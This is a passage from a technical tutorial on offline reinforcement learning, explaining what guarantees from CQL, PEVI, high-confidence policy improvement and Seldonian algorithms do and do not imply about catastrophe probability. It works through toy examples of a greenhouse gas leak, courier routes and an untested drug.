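Here |A| is the number of actions, |D(s)| is the number of records in state s, and R_max is the largest reward. C_r and C_T, which both depend on δ, bound how far the recorded rewards and transitions are likely to be from the true ones. By Theorem 3.5, the improvement is at least α/(1 − γ) times the average D_CQL. If the improvement exceeds the sampling term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

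The sampling term ζ can be large. Suppose γ = 0.9, there are two actions, rewards are at most 1, and both constants equal 1. If every state has 10,000 records and the learned policy copies the behaviour policy, the true loss is zero, but ζ is about 2.8, compared with a largest possible return of 10. Reducing ζ to 0.1 would take eight million records per state.

"Safe" here means that the average return falls by no more than ζ. As in PEVI's bound and in high-confidence policy improvement, the probability 1 − δ is only over the draw of the dataset. Suppose the previous owner never lost a plant but earned only 9.8 per episode because of some harmless inefficiency. The policy described earlier, which loses everything in one episode out of 100, averages 9.9, so it would count as a safe improvement even with ζ = 0. If the previous owner did lose plants, the benchmark already includes those losses.

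### What the theorems assume

The main theorems assume that the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues extend Theorem 3.2 to Q-functions that are linear in known features, but the bound then holds only on average over the recorded states, not at each one. They also extend it to neural networks, but only for single small training steps and under an approximation that treats the network as linear in its parameters. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

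The behaviour policy must also give nonzero probability to every action that μ might take, since otherwise the ratio is infinite. For simplicity, the proofs assume that every action occurs in every recorded state. Even then, Kumar and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain only the favourable result of a risky action, which makes the empirical target too high. The theory includes this in its sampling error term, and α must be large enough to outweigh that term.

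Theorem 3.2 requires α to exceed the sampling error divided by D_CQL, and D_CQL approaches zero as the learned policy approaches the behaviour policy. The theorem treats the learned policy as fixed, but increasing α also moves it closer to the behaviour policy. In the damp-soil example, CQL's final policy has a safety margin of α × D_CQL, which does not exceed 0.0045 for any α. If the sampling error is larger than that, no α can guarantee a lower bound for the final policy. The sampling error may still be small when α is large, because the value of a policy that nearly copies the records is easy to estimate.

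Theorem 3.3 covers the version of CQL that improves its policy before it has fully evaluated the previous one. Here μ gives more probability to the actions with the highest current estimates, and the policy lags behind μ. The value estimate remains a lower bound if the total variation distance between the two (half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities) is small enough. In the two-action example, the policy may differ from μ by up to 0.36 when μ is 0.5 and 0.5. When μ is 0.85 and 0.15, much closer to the records, the limit is about 0.02.

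### What deep implementations do

In their robot experiments, Kumar and colleagues loosely follow this last theorem by updating the policy about ten times more slowly than the Q-function. They set α with an automatic rule rather than calculating it from the theory. The rule raises α when the estimates for the highest-valued actions exceed those for recorded actions by more than a threshold, and lowers it otherwise.

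With a threshold of 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell as low as about minus a million. With a threshold of 10, on data from human demonstrations, some Q-values diverged to more than a million. On the same data, a threshold of 5 gave lower bounds. Kumar and colleagues chose the settings by looking at the predicted values of recorded states and actions. This requires no risky trials, but it does not verify the theorem's condition on α.

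*A Tutorial* (2025) notes that practical CQL also omits the region of well-fitting Q-functions that algorithms with full theoretical guarantees use. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) analyses a regularised form of CQL that has no such region and instead keeps the Q-function consistent with the data through a penalty on Bellman error. It proves a guarantee for this form that holds with probability 1 − δ.

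A single α also treats well-recorded and poorly recorded states alike. Upadhyay (2026) makes this criticism of several offline methods in *UNIQ*. In Upadhyay's test of a different algorithm, run with one random seed, the same pessimism setting scored 77.4 on data from a simulated walking robot and 13.7 on data from a simulated hopping robot.

### Predicted and actual values

Kumar and colleagues tested the lower bound on three datasets from the hopping robot. They averaged the learned policy's predicted value over recorded states and subtracted the policy's actual discounted return. A negative difference means that the prediction was too low, as the lower bound implies.

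| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, second objective | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL, first objective | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| Lowest of 20 Q-functions | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |

BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data without pushing down the Q-values. Only the two versions of CQL gave lower bounds, and the second objective was much less pessimistic, in line with the theory. It also led to better policies, with an average return of 1,866 on the medium data, against 1,028 with the first objective.

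This is good evidence that CQL prevents runaway overestimation, at least on this robot. But the test averages over states as well as actions, so it could not detect an inflated value for one common and hazardous action. In the damp-soil example, the half-and-half policy would pass with a difference of −0.18 even though the estimate for watering is too high.

Later work has mostly examined how much pessimism lowers the expected return. Zhang and colleagues trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random behaviour and found that its performance fell as the random share rose from 50 to 90 per cent. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) found that CQL's scores on a walking robot were highly sensitive to α. They propose a variant that mixes the behaviour policy into the value estimates, and its scores varied less.

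Kim and Oh also bound the suboptimality gap. Without the mixing, their bound omits sampling error and is proportional to α times a quantity that includes the ratios of the optimal and learned policies to the behaviour policy. It can therefore be arbitrarily large if either policy often takes actions that are rare in the data. For the damp soil with α = 0.1, the bound is about 2.2, which is more than the entire return that could be lost, while the policy that CQL converges to loses only 0.009. That loss comes entirely from watering damp soil, which kills the plant on about 0.9 per cent of the mornings when the soil is damp.

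## Confidence over datasets and failure probability per episode

The theorems for PEVI and CQL hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and researchers often set δ to 0.05. The bound then holds for at least 95 per cent of randomly drawn datasets. For a policy that tends a garden, the bound can hold for every dataset even if the policy kills every plant, so the guarantee does not mean that at least 95 in every 100 plants survive.

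### Two draws, one after the other

Chance enters twice. First someone collects a dataset D, and the algorithm turns it into a policy π̂. Then the policy runs, and each episode is a new draw. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy, the usual guarantee, as Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is

Pr over D [ J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

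The brackets contain the average over episodes, and the probability outside them is over datasets. A dataset is good if the inequality in the brackets holds and bad if it doesn't. With δ = 0.05, the chance of drawing a good dataset is at least 95 per cent. Even with a good dataset, we know only that the average return over episodes is within ε of the comparator's.

Pouring boiling water on a houseplant on the tenth morning doesn't reduce the return, so a policy that kills every plant this way can have a suboptimality gap of zero. If it does, every dataset that produces it counts as good. A bad dataset may produce a policy that loses a lot of reward but never harms a plant.

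Once the dataset is fixed, the policy and its catastrophe probability p are fixed too. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that the probability that a particular policy is safe can then only be 0 or 1, because its chance of causing harm either is or isn't below the chosen threshold. An intermediate probability makes sense only for the algorithm, as the probability that it returns an unsafe policy when given random data. δ can limit this probability.

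### Adding the two probabilities

Suppose we somehow knew that every good dataset leads to a policy with a catastrophe probability of at most p. Before anyone collects the data, the chance of a disaster in a given episode is

Pr(good) × Pr(disaster | good) + Pr(bad) × Pr(disaster | bad) ≤ 1 × p + δ × 1 = p + δ.

The last factor is 1 because the theorem gives no information about policies learned from bad datasets, so we have to allow for a policy that fails in every episode. If p is one in a million and δ is 0.05, the bound is still about 5 per cent. The true probability may be far lower, since many bad datasets probably do little harm, but the theorem can't show that.

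A large reduction in δ requires relatively little extra data. In Steier's general formula for guarantees of this kind, the amount of data needed is proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε². Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 13.8, which takes about 4.6 times as much data. With δ held fixed, the same increase in data would reduce ε by a factor of only about 2.1.

Without more data, the penalties have to grow, though not by much. In linear PEVI, Jin and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the square root of a logarithm that contains 1/δ. In the houseplant example, the penalty for 400 records rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and about 960 records would bring it back to 0.10.

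None of this makes watering damp soil safer. On the ninth morning, PEVI chose watering, with its 1 per cent risk of root rot, by a margin of 0.09 because the safe action had fewer records. Lowering δ to one in a million with the same records widens the margin to 0.14, because it increases the penalty on the safe action more than the penalty on watering. If p is 0.01, the combined bound falls from 6 per cent to just over 1 per cent, but no choice of δ can bring it below 1 per cent.

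Reducing ε to zero would not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues assume that the data regularly cover every state and action the optimal policy uses, and that every suboptimal action is worse than the optimal one by at least a fixed amount. With enough data, a version of VI-LCB then returns an exactly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. There is still a chance of up to δ of a bad dataset, and the optimal policy may itself have a substantial failure probability p per episode.

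### One dataset, many copies

Suppose a nursery trains one policy from a dataset and installs it in 1,000 self-watering pots. In the extreme case, there is a 5 per cent chance that the dataset is bad and the policy kills every plant, and otherwise no plants die. The expected loss is 50 plants. It would also be 50 if each pot failed independently with probability 5 per cent, but the nursery would then usually lose between about 35 and 65 plants. With a shared dataset, it loses either none or all 1,000. A second copy of the policy would not help as a backup, since it would have the same fault.

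For the same reason, δ counts only once per trained policy, however long the policy runs. If the episodes are independent once the policy is fixed, the chance of at least one disaster in n episodes is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ + np.

With δ = 0.05, p = one in a million and 10,000 episodes, this is about 6 per cent. Treating the combined 5 per cent as an independent risk in each episode would wrongly imply that a disaster is almost certain within a hundred episodes.

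A shared fault can also be easier to notice. In the nursery, the first dead plant shows that all the pots need a new policy. A milder fault, such as one that causes a failure once in a thousand episodes, could take far longer to find.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Some algorithms check a policy before they return it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents one that lets the user choose a minimum expected return and a δ. The algorithm is designed so that the probability of returning a policy whose expected return is below that minimum is at most δ.

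The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one promising candidate policy and keeps the rest for a test. The test reweights each recorded return by how much more likely the candidate was than the old policy to take the recorded actions. The reweighted returns average out to the candidate's expected return, and the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on that average. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the old policy.

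The algorithm splits the data because choosing and testing a policy on the same data could raise its error rate above δ. If it tested two policies on all the data and returned either one that passed, the error rate could be as high as 2δ.

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound. One relies on a concentration inequality, which holds for any distribution of nonnegative returns. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap, need less data but hold only approximately, so the researchers call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe". On Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, the algorithm using the concentration inequality never accepted a change with 50 episodes but accepted an improvement with 900. All three versions assume the environment stays the same after data collection.

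In experiments with repeated testing, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in less than 0.6 per cent of cases on Mountain Car, and never on a grid world or a digital marketing problem. The allowed error rate, δ, was 5 per cent, so δ can be quite a loose limit in practice. But an error here means accepting a policy whose average return is too low, so accepting one that loses everything in one episode out of 100 can still count as correct.

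Each round of training and testing is another chance to accept a bad policy. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the probability of doing so at least once in k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 64 per cent, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the 64 per cent bound still holds.

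### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues extended the idea from return to other measures of behaviour, and the framework appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if

Pr over D [ g(π̂) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses g so that a positive value means unacceptable behaviour. In their reinforcement learning algorithm, g compares two averages over episodes, one for the new policy and one for the old.

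They tested it on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, where each episode is one day and the policy sets two numbers in the formula for insulin doses. A doctor supplies a range for each number, and the algorithm considers 27 narrower ranges. Testing each of the 27 at δ = 0.05 without a correction could raise the limit on the total probability of error to 100 per cent, so the algorithm divides δ by 28, to cover the 27 candidates and the doctor's original range. The constraint is that low blood sugar must not become worse on average, as measured by a score that penalises low readings.

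A version of the algorithm without the constraint often chose doses that made low blood sugar worse. The constrained version never did so in 200 trials, and with six months of data it almost always found a new policy. With a less precise estimator, it sometimes chose worse doses, but in well under 5 per cent of trials. The guarantee is approximate because the algorithm uses a t-test.

Much depends on g. The score, for example, penalises readings below 6 millimoles per litre by the square of the shortfall, so one reading of 2, which is dangerously low, incurs the same penalty as 16 readings of 5, which is healthy. A policy could therefore cause more dangerous lows and still satisfy the constraint by raising enough healthy readings from 5 to 6.

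UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* loosely describes the guarantee as a user-chosen limit on the probability that the algorithm produces undesirable behaviour. A reader could easily mistake this for a limit on each day's risk. The website's insulin example describes the guarantee more accurately. With high probability, the algorithm will not change the pump's controller in a way that makes low blood sugar more frequent. If the old controller caused one dangerous low a month, the new one may do the same.

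### Limiting the failure rate itself

The Seldonian framework can also express a direct limit on failures. The user labels each episode as a failure or not and sets a ceiling α on the failure rate (unrelated to the α in CQL). Thomas, da Silva and colleagues describe this variant in a footnote. The guarantee becomes

Pr over D [ p(π̂) ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

This two-level form still has an outer probability over datasets, but the inner quantity is now the probability of failure in an episode. Tightening its two parameters, α and δ, takes very different amounts of data. In the simplest case, M independent episodes of a fixed policy contain no failures. If the true failure rate were above α, the probability of seeing no failures would be less than (1 − α)ᴹ, so M must be large enough that (1 − α)ᴹ ≤ δ.

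| Ceiling on the failure rate, α | Failure-free episodes needed, δ = 0.05 | Failure-free episodes needed, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |

Going from 95 per cent confidence to near-certainty takes less than five times as many episodes, while each tenfold reduction in α, the failure probability per episode, takes about ten times as many. In offline learning, the episodes must also come from records that represent the new policy, which may leave only a fraction of the dataset usable.

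Statisticians have long used the same form in tolerance intervals, which contain at least a given share of a population with a given confidence. Suppose a garden centre puts increasing weight on each of 59 clay pots until it cracks. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of all such pots are stronger than the weakest of the 59. The claim is false only if all 59 came from the strongest 95 per cent, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent.

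A weaker guarantee averages over datasets and episodes together, and 19 pots are enough for it. The next pot is as likely as any of the other 19 to be the weakest of the 20, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being weaker than all those tested. This 5 per cent is an average over all possible samples of 19. In 38 per cent of those samples, more than 5 per cent of all pots are weaker than the weakest one tested, and a garden centre can't tell whether it has one of these samples.

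The p + δ bound converts a two-level guarantee into an averaged one. If the failure rate is at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the average failure rate over datasets is at most about 6 per cent. Converting an averaged guarantee back into a two-level one gives a weaker result. An average failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that every dataset gives a policy that fails once in a hundred episodes, or that one dataset in a hundred gives a policy that always fails. By Markov's inequality, a 1 per cent average implies with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is at most 20 per cent.

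Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, use offline data to predict a range for the reward of a single future decision. They choose the two-level form because a range with the right average coverage can be consistently too narrow for the dataset someone actually has. Their method fixes the dataset but still averages over contexts, such as different patients. They note that no useful method can guarantee the failure rate for each individual context without assumptions about the distribution. A treatment policy with a certified failure rate of 1 per cent could therefore fail every patient with a condition that affects one in a hundred.

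## Constructed examples of near-optimal policies that cause disasters

A policy can satisfy a bound on the suboptimality gap and still cause disasters for several unrelated reasons, which three small environments illustrate separately. In the first, the dangerous state is rare; in the second, the best policy takes a risk; and in the third, the dataset contains no sign of the hazard. Each environment has one decision per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, so the gap is the average reward lost per episode compared with the best policy. Constructed examples can prove that a theorem permits a disaster, but they don't show how often real systems fail in these ways.

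### A rare state

A greenhouse has a gas heater, and each morning a controller either lights the burner or leaves it off. On ordinary mornings, the reward is 1 for lighting the burner and 0.5 for leaving it off, because plants grow more slowly in the cold. On one morning in 10,000 there is a gas leak, which the controller can detect. The reward is then 1 for leaving the burner off and 0 for lighting it, which blows up the greenhouse.

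The records cover 10,000 mornings, and the staff made the right choice every time, so C* is 1, the best possible value. The leak state appears about once in the records.

With two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of √(ln 160 / (2N)) for N records. For an action with no records, Rashidinejad and colleagues use an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. PEVI then truncates any negative value to 0.

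| State and action | Records | Average reward | Penalty | Value after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, light | 9,999 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.984 |
| Ordinary, leave off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leak, light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leak, leave off | 1 | 1 | 1.59 | 0 |

In the leak state, the safe action worked the only time anyone tried it, yet it gets the same value as an action nobody has tried. Jin and colleagues do not specify a rule for breaking such ties. A program that picks the first tied action on its list will light the burner if lighting comes first. The tie disappears only when the data include at least three records of the safe action in the leak state, which happens in only about 8 per cent of datasets covering 10,000 mornings.

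PEVI's bound is twice the safe action's penalty. In the leak state this is 3.2, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. On an ordinary morning it is 0.032, and the average over all mornings is also about 0.032. A controller that lights the burner during leaks loses 0.0001 per morning on average, about 300 times less than the bound. If a firm runs this controller in many greenhouses for a total of 100,000 mornings, it should expect ten explosions, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000.

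The loss is also thousands of times smaller than the smallest action gap, which is 0.5. Wang and colleagues warn against inferring from such a small loss that the policy chooses the right action everywhere, because a near-optimal policy can still err in states it rarely visits. Their lower bounds show that the difficulty extends beyond PEVI. If both the behaviour policy and the optimal policy reach a state with probability about ε, the data may contain too little about that state for any algorithm to avoid a loss of about ε.

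A larger penalty makes matters worse. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a version of the LCB rule for problems with several states and one decision. This version has no truncation, and its penalty in this example is √(2000 ln 160 / N). The constant is presumably large because that simplifies the proof. After one successful record, the safe action has a value of about −100 and the untried action has a value of −1, so the rule lights the burner without a tie. The safe action would need 2,538 records in the leak state to have the higher value, which would take about 25 million mornings.

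The controller cannot avoid a leak, and once there is one, neither action has enough data. This conflicts with the usual intuition that pessimistic policies, as Steier describes them, avoid regions where the data are uninformative. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends pessimism for fields such as healthcare, on the grounds that it favours treatments with evidence behind them. This holds when one treatment has plenty of evidence, but when the best-supported treatment has a single success, pessimism may rank it level with an untested one, or below it.

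### An optimal gamble

A courier firm chooses between two routes. The fast route gives a reward of 1, except that one trip in 1,000 ends in a fatal crash and gives 0. The slow route always gives 0.99. The expected rewards are 0.999 and 0.99, so the optimal policy takes the fast route every time. This policy has a suboptimality gap of zero and a catastrophe probability of 0.001 per trip.

The slow route never causes a crash, but a policy that always takes it has a suboptimality gap of 0.009. A guarantee that ε ≤ 0.005 would therefore rule out this safe policy but allow the dangerous one. The problem is the comparator policy, as in the example of the owner who waters damp soil to get lusher leaves.

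More data can make this worse, because only a shortage of data on the fast route keeps the couriers on the safer, slow one. Suppose the firm has 10,000 records of the slow route. With one state and two actions, the penalty is √(ln 80 / (2N)). If crashes occur at their average rate, PEVI switches to the fast route once that route has about 3,900 records.

One way to find this kind of fault is to ask what risk a reward function would accept. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, look for the success probability q at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as a safe alternative. For the two routes,

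0.99 = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0,

so q is 0.99. This reward function would accept up to one fatal crash in every 100 trips for the sake of a faster delivery. If the firm finds that outrageous, it has written down the wrong reward.

Real reward functions have had the same fault. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars in detail, and nine gave enough information to analyze their reward functions. In seven of the nine, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than a car that stayed parked. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would have been acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. Because the fault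 lies in the reward, it would affect an offline learner as much as any other.

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a heavy penalty for crashes could teach a car never to move. They reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training. The objection is weaker for an offline learner because it does not need to drive to collect its data.

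### A hazard absent from the data

A clinic has an old drug, which always yields a reward of 0.9995, and a new one. It has given each drug to 3,000 patients, and every patient on the new drug did well, for a reward of 1. The new drug may be harmless and always yield 1, or it may kill one patient in 1,000. A death has a reward of 0, so in the second case the new drug's expected reward is 0.999. The clinic should choose the new drug if it is harmless and the old drug if it is not.

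If the new drug is lethal, the chance that 3,000 patients include no deaths is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The records are then identical to those of a harmless drug. An algorithm is a rule that turns records into a policy, perhaps with the help of random numbers, so it must treat identical records in the same way. Let q be the probability that it picks the new drug when the records show no deaths. Then

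- if the drug is harmless, the algorithm picks it with probability q;
- if the drug is lethal, the algorithm picks it with probability at least 0.05q.

An algorithm that almost always adopts a harmless drug must therefore adopt a lethal one in nearly 5 per cent of datasets. To get this below 1 per cent, the algorithm would have to reject a harmless drug at least about 80 per cent of the time. This holds for every algorithm, whatever its penalty, network or training objective. The clinic can tell the two cases apart only with information from outside the records, such as knowledge of the drug's chemistry.

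PEVI's guarantee still applies when none of the 3,000 records for a lethal drug shows a death. The average from those records is wrong by only 0.001, which is less than the penalty of 0.027, so the confidence bounds hold and the dataset is not one of the unlucky ones that the theorem excludes.

PEVI also picks the lethal drug in 20 per cent of datasets, compared with the unavoidable 5 per cent. The two drugs have the same number of records and therefore the same penalty, so PEVI chooses the one with the higher average. A single death lowers the new drug's average to 0.9997, which is still above the other drug's 0.9995, so PEVI picks the lethal drug whenever the records contain one death or none.

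### The rule of three

A clean record does at least limit how large the hazard can be, just as a run of failure-free episodes limits a policy's failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a shortcut for finding this limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the largest risk r that is still compatible with n clean cases is the solution of

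(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For the clinic's 3,000 patients, the limit is one death in 1,000. The rule is meant for more than 30 cases, but with 20 it still gives 15 per cent, close to the exact 14 per cent.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. The series included no reported deaths or lost limbs from injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% from one series to another. The researchers conclude that recommending such an operation as the method of choice based on a single series is premature, or even irresponsible.

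The limit is not an estimate of the risk, which may be much lower or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. This can make some of them look more common than they are.

Three thousand records are almost no help with smaller hazards. If the new drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that the records contain no deaths. Lam and Meesena (2026) note in *Safe Start* that when any event is rare enough, counting it in a sample will usually give an estimate of zero.

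### Harm that the reward does not show

Suppose now that the records no longer include every death. The clinic records a reward of 1 for each patient who is well on leaving, and the new drug kills one patient in 100 at home a week later. The drug's average reward is still 1. After a million patients, the penalty has fallen to about 0.0015, so the learner's pessimistic estimate of the lethal drug's reward has risen.

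*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients. If the clinic hears about one death in ten, a clean record of 3,000 patients limits the true death rate to about 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000. If the clinic never hears about deaths at home, the record sets no limit on how often they occur.

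PEVI's theorem does not apply if the true reward counts deaths at home, because the clinic's recorded rewards are then not the true ones. The theorem does apply if the clinic defines the reward as health on leaving, but a policy with a suboptimality gap of zero can then kill one patient in 100. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward function gives no weight to any outcome its designer leaves out.

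### Which remedy addresses which cause

Four fairly obvious remedies are to break ties in favour of recorded actions, give disasters a much lower reward, collect more data and label harm better. Each works for only some of the causes of disaster.

| Cause | Tie-breaking | Repricing | More data | Better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare state | Yes, if the safe action has a record | No | Yes, if the records reach the state | No |
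| Optimal gamble | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hazard absent from the data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harm missing from the reward | No | Only after relabelling | No | Yes |

In the greenhouse example, a tie-breaking rule that prefers recorded actions leaves the burner off whenever the records include at least one leak. This reduces the share of datasets that could lead to an explosion from 92 to 37 per cent. The remaining 37 per cent contain no leaks, so there is no recorded action to prefer. VI-LCB already has something like this rule. In each state, it starts with the most frequently recorded action and keeps it unless it finds a higher value. But it uses only one of its batches of data to choose that starting action. With 10,000 records and a single decision, there would be about ten batches, so a lone record of a leak would probably fall in one of the others. Rashidinejad and colleagues split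 the data for the proof and say the split is unnecessary in practice.

About 63,000 mornings of data would reduce the chance of a tie in the leak state to 5 per cent. For the clinic, 15,000 patients on each drug would reduce PEVI's chance of picking the lethal one from 20 per cent to just under 2 per cent. But extra records help only if they cover the right states and actions. If the greenhouse staff stay at home whenever there is a leak, the records will never show what to do about one. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who always uses the same treatment. If a better treatment exists, the learner may incur a constant loss however many patients the doctor sees.

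The courier firm can make the slow route optimal by giving a fatal crash a reward below −9 instead of 0. Lam and Meesena study objectives that add a weighted probability of catastrophe to the average loss, and find that the weight must be roughly 1/p for both terms to matter. Changing the reward for a disaster has no effect if the disaster is missing from the records. The greenhouse records contain no explosions, so a lower minimum reward would only move the tie from 0 to the new minimum. The clinic's records contain no deaths, so they would be the same whatever reward it assigned to a death.

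The clinic could improve its labels by following patients home and counting each death as 0. The new drug's average would then fall to 0.99, and with enough records the learner would return to the old drug. But if the old drug averaged only 0.98, the new one would still be optimal, and the clinic would also have to lower the reward for a death. Labelling every kind of harm may also be impossible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make an outcome-based reward safe for a sufficiently capable agent.

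## From a gap in return to a bound on the chance of catastrophe

A policy guaranteed to have a small suboptimality gap ε can still take catastrophic actions, but if each one loses a lot of return, it can take them only rarely. The performance difference lemma makes this precise by giving a bound on the catastrophe probability p.

### The performance difference lemma

The lemma splits the gap into losses from single actions. If V*ₕ and Q*ₕ are the optimal policy's value and Q-function at step h, the action gap is V*ₕ(s) − Q*ₕ(s, a), and

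J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σ E_π̂[V*ₕ(s) − Q*ₕ(s, a)].

The sum runs over the H steps, and the average is over the states and actions that occur under the learned policy π̂. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). In *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026), Blanchet, Hao and Xu prove the form above, which holds even when several actions are equally good.

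The proof is a telescoping sum, as in *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023). By the Bellman equation, Q*ₕ(s, a) is the expected reward now plus the expected optimal value of the next state. So each action gap is the optimal value now minus both the expected reward and the expected optimal value of the next state. When we add the gaps along the path of π̂, every optimal value after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the optimal value at the start, J(π*), minus the total expected reward of π̂.

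For example, suppose the houseplant's soil is damp on the first morning, watered soil stays damp, and a policy waters every day. While the plant is alive, the action gap on day h is 0.01 × (10 − h), and the plant is alive that morning with probability 0.99^(h − 1). Multiplying the gap by this probability for each day and adding up the ten results gives 0.438. A direct calculation gives an expected return of 9.562, which is also 0.438 short of 10.

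Here each term of the gap is a true loss along the learned policy's own path, and none can be negative, so a bound on the total also bounds every term. The proof for PEVI also split the gap into parts, but those were estimation errors, and the ones that mattered lay along the optimal policy's path.

### Dividing by the smallest catastrophic gap

Let Δ be the smallest action gap of any catastrophic action. Each catastrophic action in an episode adds at least Δ to the sum, so

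Δ × (expected number of catastrophic actions per episode) ≤ ε.

The chance of at least one such action cannot exceed the expected number, which gives

p ≤ ε/Δ.

Pouring boiling water on the plant on the first morning has an action gap of 9. If ε is 0.1, a policy can do this in at most 0.1/9, or about 1.1 per cent, of episodes. A policy that does so in exactly that share of episodes, and is otherwise optimal, has a gap of 0.1, so a tighter bound would need further assumptions.

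If the kettle is a danger on every morning, Δ is zero, because on the tenth morning the action costs no return. It is then better to keep the days apart. If pₕ is the chance that the policy pours boiling water on a living plant on day h, the lemma gives

9p₁ + 8p₂ + … + 1p₉ ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, this limits p₁ to 1.1 per cent and p₉ to 10 per cent, and leaves p₁₀ free.

A loose bound on ε gives a loose bound on p. In the greenhouse, lighting the burner during a gas leak has an action gap of 1, and PEVI's theorem bounds ε by 0.032. The conversion therefore limits explosions to 3.2 per cent of mornings, although leaks happen on only 0.01 per cent of them. The bound on ε can also fail with probability at most δ, so before anyone collects the data, the chance of a catastrophic action in an episode is at most ε/Δ + δ.

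The comparator has to be the optimal policy. With any other comparator, some terms of the lemma can be negative, because the learned policy may do better than the comparator in places, and those gains can offset the loss from a catastrophe. For example, the previous owner earned 9.8 through harmless inefficiency. A new policy that averages 9.9 but loses everything in one episode out of 100 has a gap of −0.1 relative to the owner, even though its p is 0.01. Adding the owner's own shortfall of 0.2 gives a gap of 0.1 relative to the optimum and, with Δ = 10, the correct limit of 1 per cent.

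Using the bound also requires knowing Δ. The records contain no data on an action that nobody has taken, so Δ for that action has to come from the reward function and outside knowledge of what the action does.

### Risky actions

Watering damp soil on the first morning has an action gap of only 0.09, so a guarantee of ε ≤ 0.1 does not limit how often a policy does it. The guarantee does limit the deaths that follow. Suppose an action causes a disaster with probability q, the disaster costs at least L in return, and the action has no benefit to offset this. Its action gap is then at least qL. Adding up the gaps gives

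L × (expected number of disasters from such actions) ≤ ε,

so the chance of a disaster is at most ε/L. A policy that waters damp soil on every first morning kills the plant that night in 1 per cent of episodes, just under the limit of 0.1/9.

An action that risks disaster can still be optimal if its benefit outweighs the risk. The ε/Δ bound doesn't cover any disaster that follows from an optimal action, such as a crash on the courier firm's fast route, because optimal actions have no action gap.

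### A cruder bound from returns alone

Another argument does count those disasters, and it needs no action gaps. Let G be the highest return an episode can have, and suppose every episode with a catastrophe returns at most G − L. Then the learned policy's expected return is at most G − pL. It is also at least J(π*) − ε, so

p ≤ (ε + G − J(π*)) / L.

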